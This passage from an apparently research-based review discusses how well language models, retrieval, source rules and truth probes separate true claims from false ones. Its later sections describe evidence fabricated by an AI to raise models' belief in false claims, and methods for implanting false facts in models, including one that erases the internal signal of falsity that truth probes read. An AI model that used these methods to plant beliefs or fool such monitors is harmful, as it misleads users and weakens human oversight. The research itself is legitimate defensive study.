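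d_a has a weakness of its own, because it still assumes bell curves and depends on a good estimate of the slope. For Mistral, Cacioli's estimates ranged from 1.68 to 2.15 when he grouped the scores into bins of equal width, but from 1.45 to 1.59 when he put equal numbers of answers in each bin. His AUC values barely changed. It therefore makes sense to report both measures and be suspicious when they disagree.

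Cacioli also used d_a to test system prompts meant to make models more cautious or less cautious. With the cautious prompt, the criterion moved by at most 0.11, d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the two instruction-trained models declined to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. A prompt meant to shift the criterion can therefore also reduce discrimination.

### Interventions that did improve discrimination

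Dong and colleagues measured discrimination differently, by building questions with a known amount of evidence. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The normal state is 0, and a problem v is some number of steps above or below it. If the tool moves the state by m steps, the evidence for using it is

E = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is "yes" when E is above 0, which means the tool leaves things closer to normal. The table shows one set of four questions about a person's body temperature.

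| Situation | Blanket (m = +1) | Ice bath (m = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold (v = −1) | E = +1, yes | E = −2, no |
| Very hot (v = +2) | E = −1, no | E = +2, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge, so a model that always approves of blankets gets half of the blanket questions wrong. Language models classified the tools, but every answer came from the formula.

The researchers asked 44 open-weight models 1,880 such questions and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's share of "yes" answers as E increased. The steepness of the curve, a, measures discrimination. The value of E at which the curve crosses 50%, τ, measures the criterion, and a positive τ means reluctance to act. Within most model families, discrimination increased with model size. The criterion could differ sharply even between releases of the same size, as with two versions of Mistral-Small-24B whose τ values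 were +2.18 and −1.10.

Four models then went through the two kinds of training mentioned earlier, imitation of an altered copy (here shifted toward acting) and training on correct answers. Each cell gives the value before training, after imitation and after training on correct answers, measured on situations and tools not used in training.

| Model | Discrimination (a) | Crossing point (τ) | Accuracy |
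|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

An equivalence test ruled out a change in *a* of more than 0.12 after imitation only for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma. For the other two models, the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that *a* was stable. On other benchmarks, though, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its starting value for all four models.

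Better discrimination explains only part of the shift in crossing point after training on correct answers. A steeper curve moves the crossing point toward zero even if the model's underlying reluctance stays the same, but for Qwen3-8B this would have lowered τ only to about 1.0, and it actually fell to −0.02.

The improvement in discrimination didn't carry over to other tasks. On outside benchmarks that test when to call a tool, ask a question or take a step in a plan, d′ rose for some models and fell for others. Training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size. The models had apparently become better at this kind of question rather than at deciding when to act in general. A filter trained on labeled true and false statements could fail in the same way, and a test on new statements from the same source would not reveal the problem.

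Having models reason in writing before answering also improved discrimination, but only in small models. It significantly raised *a* in all four models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, with the largest rise in Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.04 to 0.42. None of the six larger models showed a significant rise, and three of them became significantly readier to act.

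## Source rules and retrieved evidence

Some filters check where a claim comes from or find documents that bear on it. These filters supply information about the particular claim, which warnings and system prompts do not. They can help a model distinguish true claims from false ones even when the model has no information about the subject, but only if the sources and documents are informative.

### A citation checker with fixed rules

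An informal post from 2026 describes Ancestor, a program that scores citations by fixed rules, without a language model. Each citation starts with 100 points and loses some for the age of the source, features of its web domain, and warning signs in the content, such as the language of conspiracy theories. If too few points remain, Ancestor rejects the citation.

Ancestor's developer ran two simulations of 100 draws each. The first used only genuine citations, from places such as government portals and scientific journals, and Ancestor accepted them all. The second drew at random from a pool of 50 genuine and 50 fabricated citations, which gave about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated ones. Ancestor rejected 19 of the fabricated citations and none of the genuine ones.

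A filter with these rates would help if it ran after the invented model from the first section, even though it rejects only 37% of false claims. It would raise rejections of false claims from 70% to 81% and leave rejections of true ones at 10%.

The simulation is weak evidence that Ancestor would do this. The developer made the fabricated citations by hand, and the rules targeted conspicuous kinds of misinformation. Fabricated health claims without an obvious warning sign often passed. A language model would probably reject many of the conspicuous fakes anyway, so Ancestor might add much less than 11 points. The fabricated sources also differed in age from the genuine ones, so the age penalty may have separated the two groups only because of how the test set was put together. The genuine citations came from established institutions, which made the test easier than if they had included accurate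 reports on obscure websites.

The absence of false rejections also doesn't establish that the true rate is near zero. Even if the 48 genuine citations were independent, the upper 95% bound on the false-rejection rate would be about 7%. But the 52 draws from 50 fabricated citations must include repeats, and the genuine draws presumably do too. Fixed rules give a repeated citation the same score each time, so repeats add no evidence. If every draw was equally likely to pick any of the 100 citations, the 48 draws covered only about 31 different genuine ones, and the bound rises to 11%. At that rate, adding Ancestor to the invented model would lower d′ from 1.81 to about 1.72.

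The developer calls the work a proof of mechanism, and the report on it is preliminary and not peer reviewed. Ancestor also evaluates citations rather than claims, and a false claim can cite a respectable source that doesn't support it. The developer therefore suggests using fixed rules for questions with exact answers, such as whether a cited article exists or contains a quoted passage, and a language model to check whether the passage supports the claim.

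### Evidence from fact-checkers

Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it judges a claim. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that the American website PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer "Not enough information".

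The main measure was macro F1, the average over the six labels of the F1 score mentioned in the first section.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 using only their built-in knowledge. Models trained to reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot and made Google's slightly worse. The table shows macro F1 for the four models with search versions. "Curated" means the model also received six summaries of PolitiFact articles.

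| Model | Built-in knowledge | Web search | Curated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When GPT-4o searched the web, it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address for only 14 of the 6,137 claims. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search much better.

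Curated evidence raised macro F1 by 233% on average. (Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls this a gain in accuracy, which is a different measure.) But the evidence consisted of article summaries that each ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the verdict. For each claim, a search program picked six summaries from a database of 24,451, and 98% of the time they included a summary of the article on that claim.

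DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by their ability to reason about it. The experiment supports the point about access better than the point about reasoning, since the summaries included the verdict and copying it takes little reasoning. Summaries without the verdict would have better tested whether the models could weigh evidence, and would have been closer to the situation with a new claim, which no fact-checker has examined yet.

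Macro F1 doesn't show how the two error rates changed. It counts a "False" claim labeled "Pants on fire" as a mistake, even though the model rejected the claim. The paper breaks down results by label for only the best and worst combinations of model and evidence. The best, GPT-4o with web search and curated summaries, gave the correct label to 95% of "True" claims and 98% of "False" ones. It therefore rejected at most 5% of "True" claims and at least 98% of "False" ones, so d′ for these two groups was at least about 3.7. It correctly labeled only 64% of "Pants on fire" claims, but it seems to have labeled most of the others "False".

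Llama 3.2 3B without evidence performed worst. It correctly labeled 78% of the "Mostly false" claims, but only 17% of the claims it gave that label deserved it, which implies that it called about 70% of all the claims "Mostly false". It recognized almost none of the "True" claims. Because the comparison is between different models, it can't show how much of the benefit of evidence came from fewer wrong rejections and how much from catching more falsehoods.

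The models were also poor at noticing when retrieval had failed. The researchers counted "Not enough information" as correct only when the matching summary was missing. By this standard, the models often gave a verdict when they should have abstained, and many of their abstentions were unnecessary. The evidence was almost always present in this test, so a filter that depends on retrieved evidence will face this problem far more often in other settings.

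### Fabricated evidence

Retrieval can also bring in false evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how much such evidence can raise a model's belief in a false claim. They had GPT-4.1 write three false claims from each of 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, for a total of 4,800. For each article, one claim was easy to recognize as false, one was of medium difficulty and one was hard.

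GPT-4.1 then produced the evidence in three roles. As planner, it wrote three social media comments implying that the claim was true. As reviewer, it assessed whether each comment seemed authentic, and as refiner, it rewrote the comment to address the reviewer's criticism. Review and rewriting could repeat for several rounds.

One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The first draft of the evidence was a comment by someone surprised to learn that eclipses affect phones. After three rounds, the evidence had become a report that Televisión Nacional de Chile had interviewed local astronomers about brief disruptions to satellite communications.

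The target models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The table gives the average belief in the hard claims, then the share of claims the model rejected. Wan and colleagues counted any score up to 3 as a rejection, so rejections include undecided answers. The last column gives results with the warning described below, which GPT-4.1 wrote.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | Three rounds | Three rounds and warning |
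|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 / 95.3% | 1.72 / 99.0% | 3.91 / 25.6% | 2.81 / 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 / 84.9% | 2.27 / 93.1% | 4.07 / 19.6% | 3.00 / 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 / 95.9% | 2.68 / 86.1% | 3.85 / 16.8% | 2.99 / 65.3% |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 / 95.5% | 2.15 / 94.4% | 4.05 / 29.4% | 2.71 / 73.7% |

Wan and colleagues report an average rise in belief of 93.0%. That percentage depends on the scale starting at 1, and the same shift on a scale from 0 to 4 would give a much larger figure. The fall in rejections is very large and easier to interpret. But the first drafts made GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo slightly more skeptical, so these models didn't accept all the evidence they were given.

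After three rounds, Qwen-turbo rejected 55.0% of the hard claims with its reasoning switched off and 29.4% with it on. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive, which makes a coherent fabrication more persuasive.

The researchers took 800 cases in which the evidence had changed GPT-5's verdict from right to wrong, and asked the model for practical advice on each. The evidence also changed its advice in 29% of them.

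It isn't clear that the models should have resisted the evidence. The prompt asked them to judge each claim from the evidence provided, and a model can't know about every local news report. Using their own knowledge and no search engine, two misinformation specialists rated the credibility of a sample of the evidence at 3.79 out of 5 on average. Believing a claim more after reading several plausible reports is usually sensible, and a model that never did so couldn't learn from true evidence. The experiment included no true claims with genuine evidence, so it can't show whether the models were too trusting in general.

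### A warning about the evidence

The proposed remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has a second model, the analyst, describe how the evidence might influence belief in the claim. The target model reads this description before the evidence. As the table shows, GPT-5's rejection rate on hard claims rose from 25.6% to 64.4% with GPT-4.1 as the analyst, but only to 47.5% with GPT-5 and 40.5% with Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, which may have helped it recognize them.

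Wan and colleagues tested the warnings only on false claims, but the warnings might also affect true ones. The analyst is instructed to give a warning if the evidence "implies that the claim is true", which genuine evidence for a true claim also does. An analyst that followed this instruction literally would warn about all supporting evidence, and the target model might become less likely to accept any claim, true or false.

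The same doubt applies to a preliminary check, in which GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as directly or indirectly supporting its claim. Wan and colleagues take this result to mean that models can recognize deceptive intent, but recognizing that evidence supports a claim is much easier than recognizing that its author wants to deceive.

The warnings may still help the target model distinguish true claims from false ones, as well as making it more likely to reject claims in general. In one example, the fabricated evidence was an X-ray analysis suggesting that Bonnie Prince Charlie was a woman. The analyst warned that no credible scholarship supported the claim and that the evidence was probably fabricated. This is an ordinary fact check, and it could help if the analyst has information that the target model doesn't use. Running the same test on true claims from the same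 news articles, each with genuine evidence, would show which effect is stronger.

### Impossible statistics

The refined fabrications had few visible flaws, but Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested evidence whose numbers can't be right. They had six models read workplace chats in which four sources estimated a quantity. Each model then gave its own estimate. In one chat, the consensus for customer retention was about 82%, but an analyst claimed 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. For a sample of 2,400 customers, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

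To measure the analyst's influence, Pradhan and Goley used

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. An SPI (source preference index) of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. A model that answers 52% in the example has an SPI of (52 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.91.

A plausible description of the analyst's method gave the analyst considerable influence over the models. Adding valid statistics increased that influence further, and adding impossible ones instead increased it about 74% as much. But technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect.

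Some models noticed the problem and followed the analyst anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, then decided to give the analyst "significant weight". Pradhan and Goley could read the reasoning of some models. In the customer retention chats, these models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but when they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

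When a model was shown only the analyst's claim and asked to review the statistics, it almost always pointed out the impossible interval. But the models also criticized every valid claim, so criticism alone didn't distinguish flawed claims from valid ones. Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. On this stricter measure, the models did badly with another kind of error, a p-value lower than the test could produce. The best model, GPT-5.4, identified it 23% of the time.

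Two system prompts asked for more scrutiny during the chats. One told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The other was a checklist of the exact checks that would expose the planted errors. The table gives the SPI for impossible statistics, then for valid ones, calculated from the reported baselines and changes.

| Model | No added prompt | Verify statistics | Checklist |
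|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. Pradhan and Goley conclude that even the checklist produced blanket skepticism, because trust in valid statistics also fell in the models where trust in impossible ones fell. Their conclusion correctly describes the lost trust in valid statistics but overlooks the wider gap.

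The gap between average SPIs is a different measure from d′, and some of the smaller changes may be noise. The larger ones suggest both better discrimination and a shift in criterion, as with the skeptical instruction on GPT-OSS. The checklist is impractical as a filter because its writer has to know the errors in advance. The general instruction to verify statistics clearly widened the gap only for Opus 4.5.

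### Knowing which sources are reliable

A model can judge evidence by the reputation of its source instead of checking the evidence itself. In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models do this when the prompt tells them to discard untrustworthy sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of Encyclopedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and anonymous conspiracy theorists. Because the topics were invented, the models being tested had to rely on the documents.

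In the first task, each model received one untrustworthy document among 15 irrelevant ones, and a question that only the untrustworthy one answered. That document might be a short story that mentions an agency's budget, for example. The right response was "I don't know". Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the dubious information nearly every time.

In the second task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different answers, and the models chose the reliable one much more often. When asked directly, they could also say which kinds of source were better. They could therefore discriminate between the sources, but their criterion for ignoring one was far too lenient.

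The first task alone can't establish this, because it included no reliable documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on that task, may have benefited from being generally quick to abstain. In the second task, where abstaining counted as an error, it answered "I don't know" more often than o3, and the smaller o3-mini beat it.

Reasoning models did better on all three tasks in the test, but reasoning made Qwen-turbo more vulnerable to fabricated evidence. The results may differ because Ahdritz and Kleiman labeled each document with a web address, which gave a model that reasoned about its sources an obvious clue. The evidence about the eclipse had no such clue after three rounds of refinement, and it appeared to come from a respected broadcaster.

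The models also did worse on pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable website. Both were written as news, so style helped less than it did in telling a newspaper from 4chan.

### A source prior in a simulated reader

If models know which sources are reliable but don't act on it, a formula could do so for them. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, simulates a reader who starts with a prior, the probability that a claim is true before considering its content, and then updates it. For a source with credibility γ between 0 and 1, the prior becomes

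P′ = γ [βP / (β + 1) + 0.5 / (β + 1)] + 0.5 (1 − γ)

where P is the original prior and β sets how much of it the reader retains. If P is 0.7 and β is 1, a credibility of 0.8 gives 0.58 and a credibility of 0.2 gives 0.52. Distrust therefore leaves the reader undecided and can't by itself lead to rejection.

A second version replaces the fixed credibility value with an estimate from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model describes what to expect from a source on a given topic and estimates how often such claims are true. It also judges the claim's wording and recalls similar claims, labeling each true or false.

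On 50 political claims from PolitiFact, average belief in false claims was 0.454 in the simple version and 0.284 in the version with Gemini. Average belief in true claims was 0.563 and 0.522, so belief in false claims fell about four times as much. The AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.868. Madhyastha attributes this partly to the source prior, which should lower belief in claims from unreliable sources.

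That explanation doesn't fit Gemini's prior estimates, which averaged 0.418 for true claims and 0.429 for false ones. They couldn't have lowered belief in false claims more than in true ones. The recalled claims are a more likely cause, because Gemini labeled more of them false when the claim under test was false (a correlation of 0.56). PolitiFact's verdicts on these claims have been public for years, so Gemini may have memorized them.

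The improvement is also uncertain. If about half of the 50 claims were false, the 95% margin of error on the difference in AUC is about 0.18, slightly more than the difference. And the beliefs are those of a simulated reader, so they don't show how a person or an ordinary chatbot would use the same information about a source.

A larger run of the simple version, on 5,000 claims, doesn't support the source prior. Raising β from 1 to 100, which makes the reader rely more on the speaker's record, lowered the correlation between belief and truth from 0.526 to 0.462. The speakers' records also came from the same body of fact checks as the labels, so they already contained some information about the correct answers.

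Madhyastha points out that PolitiFact is a difficult place to test a source prior because it mostly checks contested claims by speakers with mixed records. The value of knowing a source depends on how unevenly true and false claims are spread across sources. If one website supplies 20% of the false claims in a queue and 5% of the true ones, learning that a claim came from that site quadruples the odds that it is false. If the site supplies 20% of each, the odds don't change, and rejecting everything from it loses a fifth of the true claims without making the filter any better at telling true from false.

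## Reading the model's internal state

Source rules and retrieved documents add outside information, but a filter can also use information inside the model that the model's answers don't reflect.

### How a truth probe becomes a filter

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a few thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a statement is false. Building a filter from one takes five steps:

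1. Collect statements with known labels, preferably in matched pairs such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and the same sentence with the wrong country.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations h at one layer and one position. Researchers usually choose the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the labels. It learns a weight for each activation (together, w) and a constant b, and gives p(false) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).
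4. Test the probe on statements that it did not train on, keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the split.
5. Run each new claim through the model, compute p(false) and reject the claim if the result exceeds a threshold.

A threshold of 50% separates claims that are probably false from those that are probably true only if false statements are as common in the queue as they were in training. Suppose half of the training statements were false, but only 5% of the claims in the queue are. In the training mix, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a claim is false. In the queue, those odds are 19 times lower, so the claim has only about a 32% chance of being false. To reject only claims that are more likely false than true, the user would have to set the threshold at 95%.

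Those figures are correct only if the probe's probabilities are accurate. A safer method is to choose a tolerable false-rejection rate, score some true statements not used in training, and set the threshold so that only that share of them scores above it. With 200 true statements and a tolerance of 5%, ten would score above the threshold. The false-rejection rate on new statements of the same kind could still be from about 2% to 9%, and on other kinds of statement it could be much higher.

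The probe improves discrimination if its ROC curve lies above the one for the model's own graded answers.

### Answers that ignore what the model represents

Laubrock compared the two on public sets of 748 matched pairs. One set contained negated statements about cities, and another contained plain statements about diverse facts. The probes used activations at the last position of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the layers. Each cell gives the probe's d′, then the d′ of the model's answers. "Raw" and "final" mean before and after post-training, which turns a model into an assistant.

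| Model | Negated, raw | Negated, final | Diverse facts, raw | Diverse facts, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 / 0.80 | 4.54 / 3.10 | 2.15 / 1.79 | 2.05 / 1.84 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 / −0.88 | 4.54 / 4.54 | 1.95 / 1.41 | 2.09 / 1.68 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 4.31 / 3.80 | 1.89 / 1.61 | 1.64 / 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 / 0.06 | 4.34 / 3.46 | 1.82 / 0.81 | 1.93 / 1.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 / 1.97 | 4.54 / 4.54 | 2.24 / 1.64 | 2.26 / 1.97 |
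| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 / 4.54 | 4.54 / 4.54 | 2.28 / 1.94 | 2.15 / 1.77 |

A d′ of 4.54 is the highest value this test can give. The probes reached it on negated statements in all six raw models, while the answers of four of those models did far worse. (The raw Gemma models rarely answered with "True" or "False" at all, so their scores are less reliable.)

The raw versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement, with criteria of about −2.6 and −3.0 if false statements count as the signal. Apertus also ranked the statements in reverse (its AUC was about 0.27), so a stricter cutoff wouldn't have fixed it, but a probe could have. Someone who saw only the answers might miss this and conclude that both models were extremely skeptical and needed a stricter cutoff.

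After post-training, a probe can improve much less on the models' own answers about negated statements. Even OLMo 2's answers, the weakest, have an AUC of nearly 0.99.

Results on diverse facts better indicate what a probe might add to a finished assistant. In all six final models, the probe separated true from false statements better than the model's answers did, by 0.34 in d′ on average. If we assume that scores for true and false statements are equally spread out, and allow 10% of true statements to be rejected, the average probe would reject about 77% of false statements and the average model's answers about 65%. That would be a useful gain, but the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on labeled statements from the same set, while the models answered without examples. Some of the gap may therefore reflect quirks of the set.

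The probes were also far from perfect accuracy on these facts. Laubrock's explanation is that judging a plain statement only requires knowing the fact, and a probe can't recover a fact the model never learned. Judging a negated statement also requires combining the fact with "not". The models did this internally, but some failed to use the result in their answers.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Laubrock therefore copied internal states from fine-tuned models into their raw versions. Halfway through the layers, he replaced only the states at the positions after the statement, which held the instruction to answer and the word "Answer:". This repaired the raw models' answers, raising d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. By that depth, then, the repair was at the positions where the model forms its answer. In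 earlier layers of OLMo 2, however, copying the statement's own states transferred up to 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had also changed how that model represented negated statements.

### Stating how many items belong to a class

A user who can't access the activations might try to correct the answers by telling the model what to expect. Laubrock tried this with his German texts, which were written by people and AIs. He told the models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, much as a forewarning might state how many claims are false.

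The criterion didn't move in 24 of the 72 comparisons, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure it read. In the other 48 it moved toward "AI". Over all 72, the criterion changed by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction. The confidence interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 comparisons. But in the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a fair test, the criterion moved reliably every time and d′ did so only three times.

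The models also reacted by the wrong amount. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The raw models added between 0.18 and 1.40. After post-training, five of the six added between 3.67 and 10.93, up to about four times the correct amount. If models respond similarly to a stated share of false claims, an accurate warning could still make them reject far too many claims.

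### Probes that learn the wrong distinction

Laubrock also trained probes on plain statements about cities and applied them to negated ones. In the raw versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, d′ was −1.28 and −1.43. The probes had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not". A filter built this way would tend to reject the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and accept the false statement "The city of Bokaro is not in India". After the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe had a d′ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. Training a probe on both kinds of statement is the obvious remedy, but it can't guard against errors on other distinctions left out of the training data.

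Training the model itself to judge authorship shows the same danger. Laubrock fine-tuned the raw OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of news texts. The model's d′ was 4.28 on new texts from the same source, 2.18 on articles from a local newspaper, 1.39 on textbook summaries and −0.58 on short chat messages. With random labels, all four values were between −0.21 and 0.13.

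A probe trained on the chats could still separate AI-written from human-written ones about as well as before, so the model hadn't lost the information. It had learned to use signs that indicate AI authorship in news but human authorship in chats. A test on more news would have made the training seem to produce an almost perfect filter.

### Choosing training claims with a probe

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports on probes as filters for training data. The researchers had three models write ten texts about each of thousands of people, stories and medical terms. A language model split the texts into individual claims, and a filter removed the doubtful ones. The researchers then merged the remaining claims into new texts and fine-tuned the original model on them.

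The researchers compared two filters. The document filter kept a claim if a small checking model found support for it in the matching Wikipedia article. The internal filter used a probe on the model's middle-layer activations at the claim's last token. The probe was trained on the document filter's verdicts for a separate set of people, stories and terms, so it in effect predicted whether the article would support a claim, without access to the article.

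The table gives the share of claims in the fine-tuned models' later texts that the articles supported.

| Topic | Model | No fine-tuning | Random filter | Document filter | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral 7B | 29.6% | 53.4% | 69.5% | 76.6% |
| | Gemma 7B | 25.5% | 43.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 31.6% | 42.2% | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Plots | Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 52.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |
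| | Gemma 7B | 28.7% | 34.5% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 47.4% | 50.5% | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Medical terms | Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 41.1% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| | Gemma 7B | 43.6% | 47.9% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 33.2% | 41.2% | 57.9% | 65.1% |

The probe scored higher in all nine cases, by 4.8 points on average, though one was nearly a tie. The random filter, which serves as a placebo, raised the average from 32% to 45%, probably in large part because the fine-tuned models wrote much shorter texts. Mistral's biographies, for example, dropped from 63 claims to about 12.

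The probe tended to reject more claims than the document filter did, so the researchers kept the same number of best-scoring claims under each method. The probe's advantage therefore came from which claims it kept.

Yet the probe was worse than the document filter at detecting falsehoods, and the claims it kept were less factual. The likely explanation is that the probe also removes true claims that are unfamiliar to the model. Earlier work on short answers found that training on unfamiliar facts can make models invent more.

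Another comparison, in which the researchers trained models on text from human-written reference articles, also supports this. They assumed every claim in these articles was correct, so they counted every rejection by the probe as a mistake. Removing the rejected claims still improved later output in all eight cases where they could make the comparison. For Mistral on plots, the share of supported claims rose from 34.4% to 64.8%. They could not make the comparison in the ninth case, Llama-2 on biographies, because the probe rejected every claim.

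A false-rejection rate of 100% makes a filter useless for screening claims, but rejecting true claims does little harm when choosing training data and may help. The study is good evidence that a probe can select training text, but it doesn't show that the probe would screen claims well. It used models from 2023 and early 2024, and counted any true claim missing from the Wikipedia article as an error.

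### Falsehoods that the model has absorbed

A probe depends on the model representing a false statement differently from a true one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested what happens when someone deliberately teaches the model a falsehood. They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds:

- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.
- Subtle technical ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
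- False versions of events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.
- False reports of events after the cutoff.

They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The second, mechanistic editing, changed the specific weights associated with a fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

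For most of the falsehoods implanted by prompt or by documents, an ordinary truth probe trained on general knowledge classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false. It mostly avoided this error only when the falsehoods were egregious. A persuasive prompt can therefore mislead a truth probe without changing the model's weights, and the fabricated evidence described in the previous section might do the same.

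Slocum and colleagues then built a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to classify the one left out. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, including those implanted by prompts and mechanistic edits. But among the falsehoods implanted by training on documents, it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

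Few users could build such a probe, because it needs known examples of falsehoods implanted in the same way. It may also detect something other than falsity. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, which could have left a trace that falsehoods absorbed from real websites would lack.

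Other filters worked little better against false facts implanted by training on documents. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, and should answer from common sense and first principles, only slightly reduced its use of the implanted facts, though the same instruction sharply reduced the effect of a persuasive prompt. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference to facts implanted by documents. The model also did not discount weak sources, since the implanted beliefs were about as strong when the documents named no experts or institutions.

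When asked for criticism, models recognized some egregious falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

### A model trained to accept what it is told

Document training normally takes a new training run for each falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that accepts any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it. They wanted to give models false beliefs about their situation during safety tests.

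They then filled the tag with facts that the model had never trained on. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but its belief rate stayed at or below 20% because its responses usually mentioned where the facts came from.

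To test whether the models still represented the false facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Unlike a truth probe, the lens needs no labeled statements. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the difference almost disappeared. Models trained in the usual way on one false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for the false facts used to train the other models.

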